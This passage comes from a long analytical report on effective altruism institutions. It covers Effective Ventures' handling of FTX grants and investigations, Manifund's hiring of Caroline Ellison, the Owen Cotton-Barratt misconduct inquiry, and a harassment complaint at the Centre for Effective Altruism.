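TIME also gives evidence that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement discouraged complaints. An early Alameda employee who had not spoken up said people feared that doing so would hurt their chances of working at EA organizations. Someone who did speak up said Bankman-Fried had boasted that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over his critics. Both people were anonymous, and Bankman-Fried did not answer TIME's questions. But their accounts fit what Pace's sources said about Nonlinear, that people who criticized someone well connected could lose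 future funding. Mac Aulay also had to leave the United States after leaving Alameda, because her visa depended on her job there. A senior member of the community said some EA leaders had already distrusted her because of internal politics at CEA, which suggests that, like CFAR's panel, they judged a complaint partly by what they thought of the people involved.

It is harder to establish why the leaders continued to trust Bankman-Fried. One person who had worked closely with MacAskill blamed "greed for access to a bunch of money, but with a philosopher twist." That would be moral justification in de Bruin Cardoso's terms, but moral naivety could equally explain why someone treated the warnings as an ordinary business dispute. The leaders did not tell TIME how they had reasoned. Money cannot fully explain their trust in 2018, because Bankman-Fried was not yet a billionaire.

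### Grants lost and returned

EV had counted on receiving millions more from FTX. Some of its projects had spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet sent, so they were using EV's general funds without permission. Robinson, who became chief executive of EV's American charity in January 2023, later called this "a clear mistake". EV could also lose money it had already received. American bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate, the body that collects money for its creditors, to recover some payments the company made before it failed. These claims, called clawbacks, can succeed even if the recipient knew nothing about a fraud.

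EV repaid everything. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, pointed out in *Habryka's quick takes* that the American charity had asked a court to approve a settlement of $22.5 million, the full amount it had received in 2022. Robinson announced a total of $26.8 million for the American and British charities together. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost. Robinson replied that EV had already secured the money and would not use new donations. He also said that EV would not use past donations to particular projects, except those from FTX. He did not say who was paying. If Habryka was right, the settlement made EV even more dependent on its main funder.

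Other recipients had to decide how much to return. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports research on threats to humanity, gave back all its FTX money, according to *BERI returns all FTX funds*. A blogger who had received two grants worth $33,000 in the summer of 2022 still had about a fifth of it when FTX failed. The blogger wrote in Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite* that the remaining money belonged to someone else, but the estate was not responding to offers to return it. A summary of the post distinguishes unspent money, which recipients should give up if they can do so without great hardship, from money already spent on things like salaries and taxes. This distinction is morally reasonable, but clawback claims may exceed what a recipient has left.

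### What EV investigated and what it published

EV commissioned the Mintz investigation in December 2022. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. In December 2023, EV announced that the lawyers had found no evidence that anyone at EV had known about the fraud. The investigation and related legal work cost more than $750,000. EV has published no further details and does not plan to. Robinson said a fuller account could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers out of court.

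The published finding told the public only that EV's people were not accomplices in the fraud, and nobody had alleged that they were. It does not answer the question TIME raised, because someone could have known nothing about the fraud and still have ignored good evidence that Bankman-Fried was dishonest. The investigators may have examined the warnings thoroughly, and EV had good reasons to protect witnesses. But EV released nothing about the warnings, even though MacAskill and Beckstead had cited the investigation as their reason for not answering TIME.

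EV's staff and trustees could not easily fill the gap, because in the weeks after the collapse EV required central approval for all public statements about FTX. MacAskill tried many times to post something, but EV's lawyers strongly advised the charity not to let him. EV relaxed the rules in February 2023, and by October 2024 staff needed approval only to discuss the settlement's details and legal implications or EV's legal structure. Robinson conceded that the policy had "seriously worsened community sense-making" and had contributed to a loss of trust in EA's leaders. He was unsure whether adopting it had been a mistake, because it may have protected people from undeserved lawsuits. But he said that when EV questioned its lawyers more closely, it often found their advice too broad. Lawyers had also advised Oxfam to withhold specifics in 2011, and in both cases advice meant to limit legal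 risk reduced trust in the client.

Some effective altruists wanted another, public investigation, but Robinson opposed it. He argued that the people with useful information had legal and reputational reasons not to cooperate, and that an investigator would have to promise them anonymity, which would make the findings less convincing. He also thought that skeptics would not believe an insider and that an outsider would struggle to understand the community. These problems would make it hard to reconstruct events at FTX, but they are less of an obstacle to a short account of what EV's leaders heard in 2018 and 2019 and how they responded, since several of the people who gave the warnings had already talked to TIME.

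The Charity Commission's inquiry approved of how EV's British trustees responded to the collapse but criticized the charity's process for identifying conflicts of interest. Beckstead and MacAskill withdrew from all of EV's discussions about FTX during the crisis, but the weakness in the process was older. Robinson wrote that before the collapse EV rarely discussed its conflict-of-interest policy, and that trustees did not encourage one another to step back from decisions, even though two of them held positions at the foundation that was funding EV.

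### How EV reformed its finances, boards and donor checks

In October 2024, Robinson described EV's reforms and stressed that EV had made them on its own initiative, not on the Commission's recommendation. Many of the reforms were overdue. In mid-2022, EV's projects had combined budgets of more than $100 million, but the two charities had one in-house lawyer between them, who had just started and covered the British operations.

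EV hired a chief executive for each charity, a full-time legal team and more experienced finance staff. It set rules for when projects could spend money, required them to keep reserves and planned for what would happen if a project ran out of money. The American charity changed its auditor. Every trustee on both boards left over the next two years, for reasons that included burnout, disagreements with EA's leaders and an investigation into one trustee's conduct. EV began to look for operational experience in new trustees, having previously emphasized philosophy and familiarity with EA. Candidates had to declare conflicts of interest and list possible controversies about themselves, and EV contacted people who had worked with them, including some the candidates had not suggested. EV also gave staff a way to contact the boards anonymously and revised its anti-harassment policy.

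Donor vetting is the reform most closely connected to FTX. EV now investigates the background of anyone who gives or seems likely to give more than $50,000, and keeps a list of people whose money it will not accept. At least one project has decided not to approach a donor as a result. Robinson estimates that these checks would probably not have uncovered the fraud. EV's screening software relies mostly on legal records and public reports, and Bankman-Fried had a clean record. Finding out what he had done would have required expert auditors with access to FTX's accounts, and no charity could have demanded that access.

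But the new policy also gives more weight to a donor's character, even where there is no evidence of a crime. The early Alameda employees had offered that kind of information about Bankman-Fried. A charity following EV's current rules in 2022 might have asked them about him and then refused his money, or at least not spent it before it arrived. The policy depends on staff being willing to act on unflattering reports about a rich ally, and when Robinson wrote, EV had not yet returned a donation because of such concerns.

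The boards still chose to break EV up, because most projects wanted to leave and separate charities would each have their own board and no longer share each other's legal and financial risks. But small organizations must now do their own vetting, often with no finance or legal staff.

### Manifund hires Ellison

Manifund is one of these small organizations, although it was never part of EV. In March 2022 its founder, Austin Chen, applied to the Future Fund for $500,000 to set up a charitable program. He applied on behalf of Manifold Markets, a forecasting company he had co-founded. *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026) reports that the program became Manifund, which says it has since funded nearly 500 projects with almost $20 million. Many of these projects are on AI safety. Manifund also runs a startup incubator and acts as a fiscal sponsor for some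 grantees, as EV did for its projects.

Ellison left custody on January 21, 2026, after about 440 days. She still faced three years of supervised release and orders to forfeit assets, according to Particle.news' *Caroline Ellison Released From Federal Custody After 14 Months in FTX Case*. BeInCrypto's *What’s Next For FTX Culprit Caroline Ellison After Her Prison Release* (2026) reports that the SEC had barred her for ten years from executive positions at public companies and crypto exchanges. These restrictions don't appear to rule out a staff job at a nonprofit.

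Chen invited Ellison to Manifest, a festival that Manifund had helped start, because he liked her writing and wanted to meet her. She came to his booth and asked about joining his team. She began a work trial on July 13, less than six months after leaving custody, and joined full-time on August 10. Until September 11 she worked under the name "Carol", answering Manifund's users and publishing posts. *Work at Manifund or Mox* (Carol N, 2026) invited people to apply for jobs there eight days before Manifund revealed who she was.

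The announcement, *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026), includes an explanation from each author. Chen said that he felt "a keen debt" to the Future Fund, which had paid for a retreat that drew him into EA and a conference where he met his wife. He acknowledged that FTX had done wrong and harmed its users, including him. He believed in redemption and thought Ellison had earned a chance by admitting her faults, helping creditors recover their money and serving her sentence. He also said that Manifund needed talented people and that she was already useful, having built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions of five to six figures.

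Chen apologized for what he called a "minor deception". He still endorsed the pseudonym, arguing that people with famous names often work under another one, but conceded that Manifund had compromised on transparency. Ellison wrote that she was "deeply sorry" for what she had done and understood why some people would not want to work with her. She said she had used a pseudonym during her work trial because she did not want to be publicly announced and then lose the job a month later.

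### Second chances, and the objections to this job

Hardly anyone argued that Ellison should never work again. Robinson, writing as chief executive of CEA, said that he believed in second chances, had once managed Open Philanthropy's criminal justice reform program, and hoped she would find good uses for her skills. The case for rehabilitation is strong. She pleaded guilty, her testimony helped convict the man who ran the fraud, and she completed her time in custody. Former prisoners who cannot find work have few ways to show that they have changed. These reasons support employing her, but most of the objections were to the particular job she got.

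Robinson objected mainly to Ellison's role. He wrote that a recent conviction for financial fraud would disqualify someone from a finance job at CEA, whatever the effect on its reputation. Ellison's job covered Manifund's technical systems, operations and customer support, and the tool she built worked on its transaction records. Chen pointed out that anyone could inspect Manifund's finances, its source code and her changes to it. Most charities are less open, and this openness would make some kinds of wrongdoing harder to hide. But Ellison's tool found large errors in Manifund's transactions, so public records alone had not been a reliable check. Chen also said he had been the only person behind Manifund before Ellison joined. A nonprofit that small cannot easily have one employee handle money and another review the records, which is the standard protection against fraud and mistakes.

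Chen's hiring process raised similar doubts. In a comment on the announcement, a reader called Electrace noted that most of his reasons were personal and asked whether he had advertised the job or considered anyone else. Chen replied that his debt to the Future Fund explained only why he had been willing to consider an unpopular candidate, and that he had made the decision after interviewing Ellison, testing her work and assessing Manifund's needs. A work trial is good evidence of skill but weak evidence of how someone would behave with less supervision or under financial pressure.

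Robinson also thought it was too soon. He argued that a community Ellison had harmed should not simply trust her again, and that she had not earned so quick a move from prison to a position with influence over money and philanthropy. He had led EV's American charity through the crisis and said that EA institutions had lost tens of millions of dollars and years of work. He did not say how long she should wait or what would persuade him, and without some standard the wait could be indefinite. Robinson suggested that finance and philanthropy were the wrong places to start, and she could have spent a few years in software or research with no access to other people's money.

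The timing was also awkward because FTX's estate is suing Manifund. The estate sued Manifold Markets in 2024 for $508,000, added Manifund to the case in July 2025 and now demands at least $1,508,000. Piancey criticized Chen for keeping money from FTX's creditors while hiring one of the people responsible for their losses. Chen says that Manifund distributed most of the grant to charities and offered to return the rest. He put its unrestricted assets at about $400,000, enough to run for three to six months, so it could not repay even the original claim without help. That is a fair answer about the money, but Manifund still appears to have a conflict of interest because it employs a former head of the business whose estate is suing it.

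The pseudonym is harder to defend than the hire. Ellison's reason for using it, that she might not get the job otherwise, no longer applied after August 10, but she kept using it for another month. During that time, users and donors dealt with "Carol" without knowing that she had a conviction for fraud, and people who answered the recruitment post could not know whom they would be working with. Some might not have minded, but Manifund didn't let them decide for themselves. This was less serious than Oxfam's incomplete reports, because Manifund was not hiding harm to anyone and disclosed the truth without outside pressure. But Manifund advertises its transparency, and it withheld a fact that Chen knew many people would care about. It could have offered Ellison the same second chance under her own name.

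### After the announcement

Cate Hall, one of the first people to comment, called the hire "truly terrible judgment" and predicted that it would hurt Manifund and other EA organizations. Within a day, Chen wrote that it "might be lights out for Manifund", though he hoped not. CEA stopped giving Manifund a platform, such as a recruiting booth at its events, for the foreseeable future. Toon (2026), in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*, described the fallout as catastrophic and overstated CEA's decision as a ban.

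CEA had little other leverage. Manifund has never received a grant from Coefficient Giving and gets most of its income from a 5 percent fee for matching donors with projects. Its independence from the usual funders let it ignore their likely disapproval. People who admire the decision can see this as a reason to want more sources of money, while critics can see it as a drawback. Relying on fees also left Manifund vulnerable, since donors can stop using the platform at any time.

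Chen has since considered making a large personal donation to help settle the lawsuit, and said he was open to this if it would let Manifund work with Ellison in a way the community endorsed. He worried that many people would refuse to work with Manifund even if it returned all the money. In late November, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a critical article about where EA's money goes, carried a photograph of Ellison and described her as a recent addition to Manifund's staff. This is only one example, but it fits Hall's prediction that a hire Chen and Ellison made by themselves would be used to criticize the whole movement.

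## Effective Ventures and the complaints about a trustee

TIME published an article about sexual harassment in effective altruism a month before it reported the warnings about Bankman-Fried. One of the unnamed men in the article was a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity, EV UK. A member of EV's Community Health team, which handled complaints, had known about the incident since 2021. EV therefore had to investigate both the trustee and the team while it was still dealing with the collapse of FTX.

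### Seven women's accounts

TIME's February 2023 article drew on interviews with more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Seven women connected to the movement alleged misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The magazine checked their accounts against documents and with people the women had told soon afterward. It did not name the accused men, because some of the women feared retaliation.

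The women partly blamed the movement, whose mostly male members often worked, lived and slept together. Several said that polyamory encouraged men who controlled career opportunities to draw younger women into uncomfortable relationships. TIME had no data linking polyamory to harassment. Its only figure for how common polyamory was in EA, about 30 percent, was one former data scientist's estimate. The claims about power have more support. Many of the women asked for anonymity because a few people and organizations controlled the best jobs. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who had volunteered at EA conferences, wrote on the movement's forum in November 2022 that men controlled most access to funding and opportunities. One commenter called her post bigoted against polyamorous people, and she later took it down.

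A woman who had spent seven years in a mostly male part of EA described a similar problem in a comment on the article. A few men controlled her access to shared offices, networking events and extra funding, and at least one had shown romantic interest in her. She had never complained, partly because so few women worked in her field that people would have known who she was. She did not blame the Community Health team and could not think of anything it might have done to help.

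The article also described a shared house in San Francisco that had no formal tie to EA, though about a third of its residents were effective altruists. A woman accused her former boyfriend, who helped run the house, of sexual misconduct. His co-leader, also a woman, supported the accuser and alleged that he had once climbed into the co-leader's bed without consent. Both women said the other residents then turned on the co-leader. The man denied both allegations and said the co-leader was using them to keep control of the house. In a shared document, one resident assumed that 1 to 10 percent of people had committed sexual assault and calculated a 27 to 96 percent chance "that you are living with someone who has done something horrible." Those figures match the chance that at least one of about 31 randomly chosen people has committed sexual assault. That chance is almost no evidence about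 whether a particular man accused by two women did so.

Julia Wise, who received complaints for the Community Health team, objected that the article did not accurately convey how her team or the wider community responded to such behavior. She said the team had already acted on some incidents, for example by banning the accused from its spaces, that it had offered help in others but received no answer, and that it had never heard of some. She also said the team had not had a chance to explain what it had done. Her objection was fair about the San Francisco house, which CEA did not run. But she did not say which incidents belonged in which group, so readers could not check, and she soon conceded that the action she had taken in one case was not enough.

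### What the team did with complaints

Wise told TIME that she had received roughly 20 complaints a year in her seven years on the job, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. That is about 140 complaints, with an awkward remark counted the same as an alleged assault. The total can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported and EA has no membership list. More than 6,000 people attended its global conferences in 2022, but many others only read the forum or go to a local group, and some of the accused had only attended an event years earlier.

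Surveys can reach some of the people who never complain. In May 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community Health & Special Projects* described a project to study the experiences of women and gender minorities in EA, using conference feedback, an annual survey of the movement and the community health team's case records. The update also says that staff handled complaints by listening to people, talking to those whose behavior had upset others, barring some of them from the Centre's events and warning other organizations about known problems. People could report anonymously through a form or ask for a live text chat from an anonymous account.

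The team preferred to restrict people privately. Wise wrote in 2022 that this protected both the community and the reputations of people who might be innocent. She also listed giving people "a second or third chance" among the considerations she had to balance. After TIME quoted the phrase, she explained that she had meant things like inappropriate comments, not assault. Private restrictions are a reasonable compromise when the evidence is uncertain, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are too weak, so they depend on the judgment of whoever imposes them.

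Complaining to the team also carried some risk. A reader asked whether it had ever taken action against someone who complained to it. The team replied that it did not want to discourage reports but could not promise never to act against a person who made one, because people in a dispute often complain about each other. Another reader worried that team members who also advised EA Funds, a grantmaker within EV, might pass on an unproven complaint about an applicant. Nobody showed that this had happened, but people who already feared losing funding had reason to want the two roles kept separate.

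### The report to Wise in 2021

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher, joined EV UK's board in 2020. A woman told TIME that an influential figure in EA had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview. She said she was surprised to find she would be staying at his home, and that he told her "he needed to masturbate before seeing me." Cotton-Barratt identified himself as the man and apologized. He said the two had been friends who were experimenting with unusual frankness, including about sex, and that he had masturbated before she arrived and told her afterward. He had suggested her as a candidate but said he did not work for the organization interviewing her and had no part in its decision. He accepted that he had held power over her and that she had felt pressure to go along with his manner.

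The incident happened more than five years before the article, and the woman reported it to Wise in 2021. Wise told her that she was a friend of Cotton-Barratt, though not a close one. They went ahead with Wise handling the report because neither could think of a better option, although the woman thought it unhealthy for EA that people with power were so entangled. Wise then talked to Cotton-Barratt about his behavior and alerted several of his colleagues so that they could step in if they saw signs of something similar. Researchers he mentored received an email inviting them to bring concerns to Wise. Cotton-Barratt apologized to the woman, who told Wise that she felt relieved and appreciated the help.

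This was a better response than many complainants get, but it did much less for women he might approach later. Wise knew of four situations. She had heard about the first from a third party, and the woman involved did not reply when Wise asked whether she had concerns. The second was the one in TIME. Wise discovered the third by asking another woman on a hunch. Cotton-Barratt told her about the fourth himself a few months before the article, and she did not contact the woman involved. None of the other three seemed as serious to her as the one in TIME, but she later wrote that they formed a pattern she should have taken more seriously.

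Wise told both EV boards about Cotton-Barratt on February 3, 2023, after reading the article. He resigned on February 11 and gave up his roles at Wytham Abbey, EV's event venue near Oxford, and in organizing a summit on existential risk. Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues announced in *EV UK board statement on Owen’s resignation* that an outside law firm would examine his behavior and the team's response. They noted that his account differed from TIME's in scope and emphasis, but that he believed he had made significant mistakes and regretted his behavior in other cases too. When a reader asked whether anyone would have investigated him without the article, Wise answered that she hoped she would eventually have seen the need to tell the board, but that she might not have.

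### The boards' findings

EV's British and American boards jointly hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills and published their conclusions almost a year later, in January 2024. According to Effective Ventures' *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*, the investigators interviewed Cotton-Barratt, Wise, her manager Nicole Ross, the philosopher Toby Ord and multiple women, and read messages from the time. Ross sat on the American board but took no part in its deliberations. The boards wrote the published findings themselves, based on the firm's report.

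The boards agreed unanimously that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was. Multiple women said the frequency and content of his advances had upset them. Some of the women could not easily avoid him, including one who was staying at his house. He kept trying to contact at least one woman after being asked to stop. Some of the incidents came after Wise had told him that such behavior was inappropriate. He also had not consistently acknowledged conflicts of interest, though he had stepped back from at least one professional matter. The boards called this sexual misconduct and concluded that it had caused substantial harm, some of which he should have foreseen. Cotton-Barratt accepted the overall picture but disputed the finding about continued contact.

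The boards also found that the Community Health team had made important mistakes, none of them intentional. It had handled some reports about him reasonably but not others, and had not tried hard enough to get more information from at least one of the women. The boards had no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise in his favor, but thought the appearance of bias had undermined her investigation. They considered firing or suspending members of the team, but decided that neither the members' intentions nor the effects of their mistakes justified it. Wise and Ross apologized. Ross wrote that if she had learned the details and checked Wise's decisions, the team would probably have acted differently and prevented some of the harm.

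The boards banned Cotton-Barratt from activities hosted or sponsored by EV for two years from his resignation, until February 11, 2025. The ban covered employment, contracting, volunteering, events, retreats and membership of shared offices. He could still visit an office for a particular meeting and post on the EA Forum. He had to complete training on sexual misconduct before taking part in any of the banned activities again. The boards could veto any grant to him from an EV project. After the ban, he would have to appeal to them before attending an overnight event or joining a shared office. Almost half of the two years had passed when the boards announced these terms, and CEA had already been keeping him out of its events.

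### What Cotton-Barratt accepted and disputed

In his reply, Cotton-Barratt wrote, "I deeply regret my actions, which were wrong and harmful." He agreed to follow the restrictions and said it was fair to expect him to have known better. In 2023 he had counted four other occasions when he expressed attraction to someone and regretted it. He explained that he had understood formal power, such as an employer's, but had been nearly blind to the influence that came with being older and better connected. In April 2025 he wrote more about these blind spots in *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes*, a thread on the forum.

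The finding he disputed was that he had repeatedly contacted someone after being asked to stop. He thought he knew which woman it referred to, but was not sure she had spoken to the investigators, and wondered whether the finding was a garbled version of something he had told them himself. In the case he knew of, he had considered the matter settled and had not realized that some of his messages came across as continued interest. A reader who defended him said he had evidence in writing against the finding. He replied that he did not completely agree with the reader's description of his view, and that he could not show the boards evidence without risking the woman's anonymity.

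He also doubted at first that more than one woman had complained about how often he made advances. After more thought he found it plausible, because he tended to overestimate how much women returned his interest. He was not sure that the team had ever received more than one unprompted complaint about him, and Wise had said in 2023 that only one woman had come to her unprompted with a complaint. This is compatible with the boards' reference to multiple reports, since Wise had learned about some of the cases from a third party and from Cotton-Barratt himself. But a reader of the boards' announcement could easily have thought that several women had gone to the team on their own.

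In the comments, people who knew Cotton-Barratt defended him as conscientious and blamed his behavior on a poor grasp of other people's feelings and of his own power. A woman writing under a pseudonym, who had met him in her late teens, said he had always made her feel safe and had helped her through a manipulative situation involving other people. Someone who had worked closely with him disagreed, writing anonymously that he had favorites and had treated others very poorly. Cotton-Barratt said he was sorry to hear it and invited the person to tell him more. Other readers pointed out that the women who had complained had no one to defend them in this way because they were anonymous. Cotton-Barratt wrote that he believed they were all honorable and that it would be ridiculous to question their reports of bad experiences.

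The character references may be some evidence about his motives, but they are weak evidence about whether he would do it again. As one commenter noted, well-meaning people can do a lot of damage when they underestimate their own power. The boards' finding that similar behavior continued after Wise had spoken to him is more informative, although that behavior predates his public apology and the work he says he has done since.

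### Why one person's judgment decided so much

Wise's list of mistakes largely matches the boards' list. She wished she had asked the women for permission to consult a colleague or hand over the case, contacted the woman whom Cotton-Barratt said he had made uncomfortable, and told him more clearly what he had to change. She also wished she had raised her concerns earlier and more clearly with people at CEA and EV. These were errors of judgment, but EV had given her few rules that might have prevented them.

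The team had no formal way to deal with conflicts of interest. Wise disclosed her friendship, but this left the complainant to choose between having a friend of the accused investigate and going without help. Wise also had a second conflict, because Cotton-Barratt was a trustee of the charity that housed her employer, CEA. EV's boards rarely interfered in their projects at the time, so this conflict may have had little practical effect. But a rule about friendships would not have covered it, and reassigning the case within the team would not have removed it.

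EV also had no policy on when the team should tell the boards about a complaint. In 2021 Wise told Ord, then a trustee of EV UK, because he worked with Cotton-Barratt at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. She also told part of the story to Ross, who later served on the American board. She did not think through what it meant that Cotton-Barratt was himself on the board, and did not raise this with Ord or Ross. The woman in the TIME case had not asked her to keep the matter from the board, so confidentiality does not explain why she didn't raise it. Cotton-Barratt remained a trustee for roughly two years after the report.

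Only Wise knew about all of the cases. Most of her teammates learned of the concerns after TIME published its article. At CFAR, several employees had each noticed something troubling about Brent Dill, but they never put their observations together. Wise had all the information, but nobody was in a position to question how she interpreted it. A second caseworker with no ties to Cotton-Barratt might well have asked why his behavior kept recurring.

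Effective Ventures said the women interviewed in the outside inquiry were ones Wise already knew had relevant experience of Cotton-Barratt, so the investigators may have missed anyone who had avoided her team. The inquiry also covered only this case, and readers asked why it did not examine how the team handled sexual misconduct in general. In a thread begun by Chana Messinger, then the team's interim head, CEA's temporary chief said he was about 70 percent confident that CEA would hire outsiders to audit the team's general processes. He added that such reviews usually led to no major changes.

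### What the boards kept private

Only EV's boards and lawyers saw the law firm's full report, so the people interviewed could not respond to it directly, though Cotton-Barratt and the Community Health team saw a draft of the announcement and obtained small corrections. The boards explained that several interviewees had asked for anonymity and that all had taken part voluntarily. Future witnesses would be less willing to talk if they expected identifying details to become public. Even the boards may not have known who the women were. Cotton-Barratt believed that only he, the Community Health team and the investigators knew.

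This is a strong argument. In 2018 CFAR's panel had named a woman who spoke in confidence, and Nonlinear had just published private information about two former employees. In a community this small, a date or a job title might have identified someone. One reader also argued that the announcement would have been unbalanced if the boards had published the evidence in Cotton-Barratt's favor but kept the evidence against him confidential.

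The announcement nevertheless left out evidence that the public needed, including how many women the investigators interviewed, when the incidents happened and how the boards resolved the disputed finding. Without dates, readers could not tell whether Cotton-Barratt's conduct had improved over time. The boards acknowledged the problem and advised readers to change their views less than they would if they had all the details. They also said openly that EV's projects would soon make their own decisions about him without the full facts.

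EV could have reduced this loss without exposing anyone. It could have asked Herbert Smith Freehills to state publicly that the boards' summary was faithful to its report. It could also have let a trusted outsider read the report and say whether the penalties fit the findings. Readers still couldn't have weighed the evidence themselves, but they wouldn't have had to rely entirely on boards that were judging a former colleague. EV was still much more open here than about the Mintz inquiry into FTX, since it published specific criticisms of a former trustee and of its own staff.

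### Reforms to the complaints process

The team reviewed its own work while the lawyers carried out their review. Wise and Ross wrote accounts of what had gone wrong, and a colleague reread the reports about Cotton-Barratt to consider how the team might have handled them differently. The team showed anonymized versions of past cases to outsiders and consulted seven professionals in human resources, law, consulting and ombuds work. Messinger oversaw the team's review and did not report to Ross during it. She listed the resulting changes in a comment on the boards' announcement.

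| Weakness in the Cotton-Barratt case | Change by January 2024 | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A friend of the accused investigated | Caseworkers declare weaker personal ties and can hand over cases more easily | A colleague may have ties too |
| One person made most of the decisions | More than one person sees most cases, especially those about powerful people | Confidentiality can limit who may see a case |
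| The team did not pursue information from one of the women | Staff seek out more information more readily | People may not want to talk |
| Nobody else could spot a pattern | A planned system flags complaints about the same person | It misses people who never contact the team |
| The boards did not know | Staff are readier to inform boards, lawyers and personnel departments | The formal policy was unfinished |
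| The accused helped oversee CEA | The team plans to ask someone outside EV for an independent view | It may not always find a suitable person |

Staff also began giving clearer feedback to people whose behavior had to change, set automatic reminders to follow up on old cases, and met monthly to check that they were using the new practices. In one difficult case, Wise said, two caseworkers studied the information and wrote separate proposals before agreeing on what to do. This took longer but kept the second person from simply deferring to the first. Some of the changes had begun before TIME's article, as the team grew.

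EV's boards ordered the team to write formal policies on conflicts of interest and on when to inform the boards, which EV's lawyers had to approve. The boards also began consulting the team before appointing trustees. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* lists streamlined whistleblowing policies and an updated anti-harassment policy among EV's wider reforms after FTX. These measures address the faults in this case more directly than training for all staff would have. But EV and the team published no figures showing whether more people came forward afterward, or whether those who did were treated better.

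In a separate project in 2023, Wise was setting up a small task force to recommend reforms across EA organizations, including better rules on conflicts of interest and support for whistleblowers. She knew the subject well, but she was an awkward choice to lead the task force while investigators were examining how she had handled a conflict of interest herself. The team also built a tool to map how the boards, staff and advisers of EA organizations overlapped.

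### After EV's projects separated

The boards had decided to break up EV two months before they announced the ban, and they warned that their decisions would bind projects only while those projects belonged to EV. A project that left could set its own harassment policy and decide whether to work with Cotton-Barratt. The requirement that he appeal to EV's boards would end when EV did. Projects could still get help from EV as they left. A comment in *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to “intelligence” and “value alignment”* credits EV's staff with helping Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to pledge part of their income, set up its governance when it became independent.

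The ban ended in February 2025, the same month Forethought left EV. Forethought's *Owen Cotton-Barratt* lists three articles he wrote with colleagues that year, the first published on March 14, on subjects such as using AI to reduce existential risk. This is consistent with the boards' terms, which let individual projects decide whether to work with him once the ban was over and he had completed his training. But the decision soon passed to organizations that, as the boards had warned, would have to make it without the full report.

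In 2023 the Community Health team considered leaving CEA, EV or both, but it stayed at CEA. Leaving would have given it more independence from the people it might have to investigate, but would have made coordination somewhat harder. The team also considered doing more work in AI safety, including investigating concerns about individuals there. Messinger acknowledged that the team would have fewer ways to act in that field, where it could not keep people out of most events, but thought the field might be important enough to justify the effort. One reader warned that EA could be blamed for misconduct it had little power to stop.

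CEA was the last project to remain in EV, so the reforms lasted longest there. But they covered complaints from the community better than complaints from CEA's own staff. According to *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, CEA's lawyers told an employee in October 2025 that outside counsel had found that a colleague's conduct toward her met the definition of harassment.

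## Harassment at the Centre for Effective Altruism, 2024 to 2026

In late 2024, within a year of the reforms that followed the Cotton-Barratt case, an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) wrote a document about a colleague, Frances, who helped organize CEA's conferences. Two outside reviews later found that the document was harassment. Frances published her account, *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, on February 27, 2026, and gave the employee the pseudonym "Riley". CEA's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, replied on March 3. He apologized and did not dispute her main facts. The document and both reviews remain private, so the public knows the investigators' conclusions only from what Frances has quoted or summarized.

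### Nine months without action

Frances survived a sexual assault in the summer of 2024 that was unrelated to CEA or effective altruism. She alleges that Riley's document, written that November, contained a sexualized description of the assault, speculation about her mental health and comments on her private life. He also described asking her out twice while they were colleagues. Riley's explanation is public only secondhand. Frances says CEA's lawyers told her that he had been trying to decide whether to stay at CEA, and that the document was not only about her.

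Riley first sent the document to five people, including human resources (HR), Robinson and his own manager. HR later gave it to a new chief operating officer, and CEA's lawyers also received it. By the end of Frances's appeal, at least 11 of CEA's roughly 50 employees had had access to it. That number somewhat overstates how freely the document circulated, because, as one reader noted, an employer would normally consult its lawyers and senior managers about possible harassment. But Frances says none of the recipients reported it, even though CEA's staff were supposed to report harassment to several of them.

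A few months after receiving the document, one recipient read parts of it aloud to Frances and repeatedly warned her not to let HR know. Frances then wrote to CEA's Community Health team. By her account, the team tried to step in, but CEA told it to stay out of an HR matter. Her partner added in a comment that Community Health got Frances's and Riley's teams moved into separate rooms. HR said it would handle the rest, and Frances heard nothing more. She avoided the office cafeteria, and she says her health got worse.

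In August 2025, nine months after Riley wrote the document, Frances formally complained to CEA's lawyers. Robinson confirmed that CEA began investigating only then.

### A process focused on Riley's complaint

According to Robinson, the document was mainly about complaints Riley had made to HR about a colleague's behavior. Robinson did not identify the colleague. CEA had to keep the complaints confidential, take them seriously and avoid retaliating against Riley. Robinson said staff focused on this so narrowly that they did not recognize or investigate the inappropriate material in the document. He admitted that this was "a significant error" by multiple people, that his own conduct had contributed to the harm, and that CEA should have investigated without waiting for Frances.

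Frances found this explanation illogical. She argued that the document raised two separate matters, Riley's complaint and his conduct toward her. HR could have told him to stop sharing it, asked him for a version without private information about other employees, and dealt with his conduct separately. This would have protected his right to complain.

One reader defended CEA, arguing that an employer should not alert the subject of a complaint or punish the person who made it, and that the whole document may have looked like a messy grievance with too much personal detail. But nobody has established that Frances was the subject of a complaint, and her partner wrote that no one at CEA had raised any concern with Frances about herself during those nine months. The partner also said that the second investigator had interviewed everyone involved, so he had the context the reader thought was missing,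 and he still found harassment.

Robinson's account plausibly explains why HR missed the problem at first. It is less convincing about the following months, because Community Health had raised the matter with CEA by then. It also does not explain why recipients outside HR, who were not evaluating Riley's complaint, did nothing.

### The first finding

CEA hired outside counsel to decide whether Riley had harassed Frances after the director of her team pushed for an external review. CEA's own lawyers conducted the interviews, although their team had also received the document. Frances asked to see it, with redactions if necessary. The lawyers did not show it to her before counsel reached a decision, which the second investigator later criticized. When she published her account, she had still seen only a summary by CEA's lawyers.

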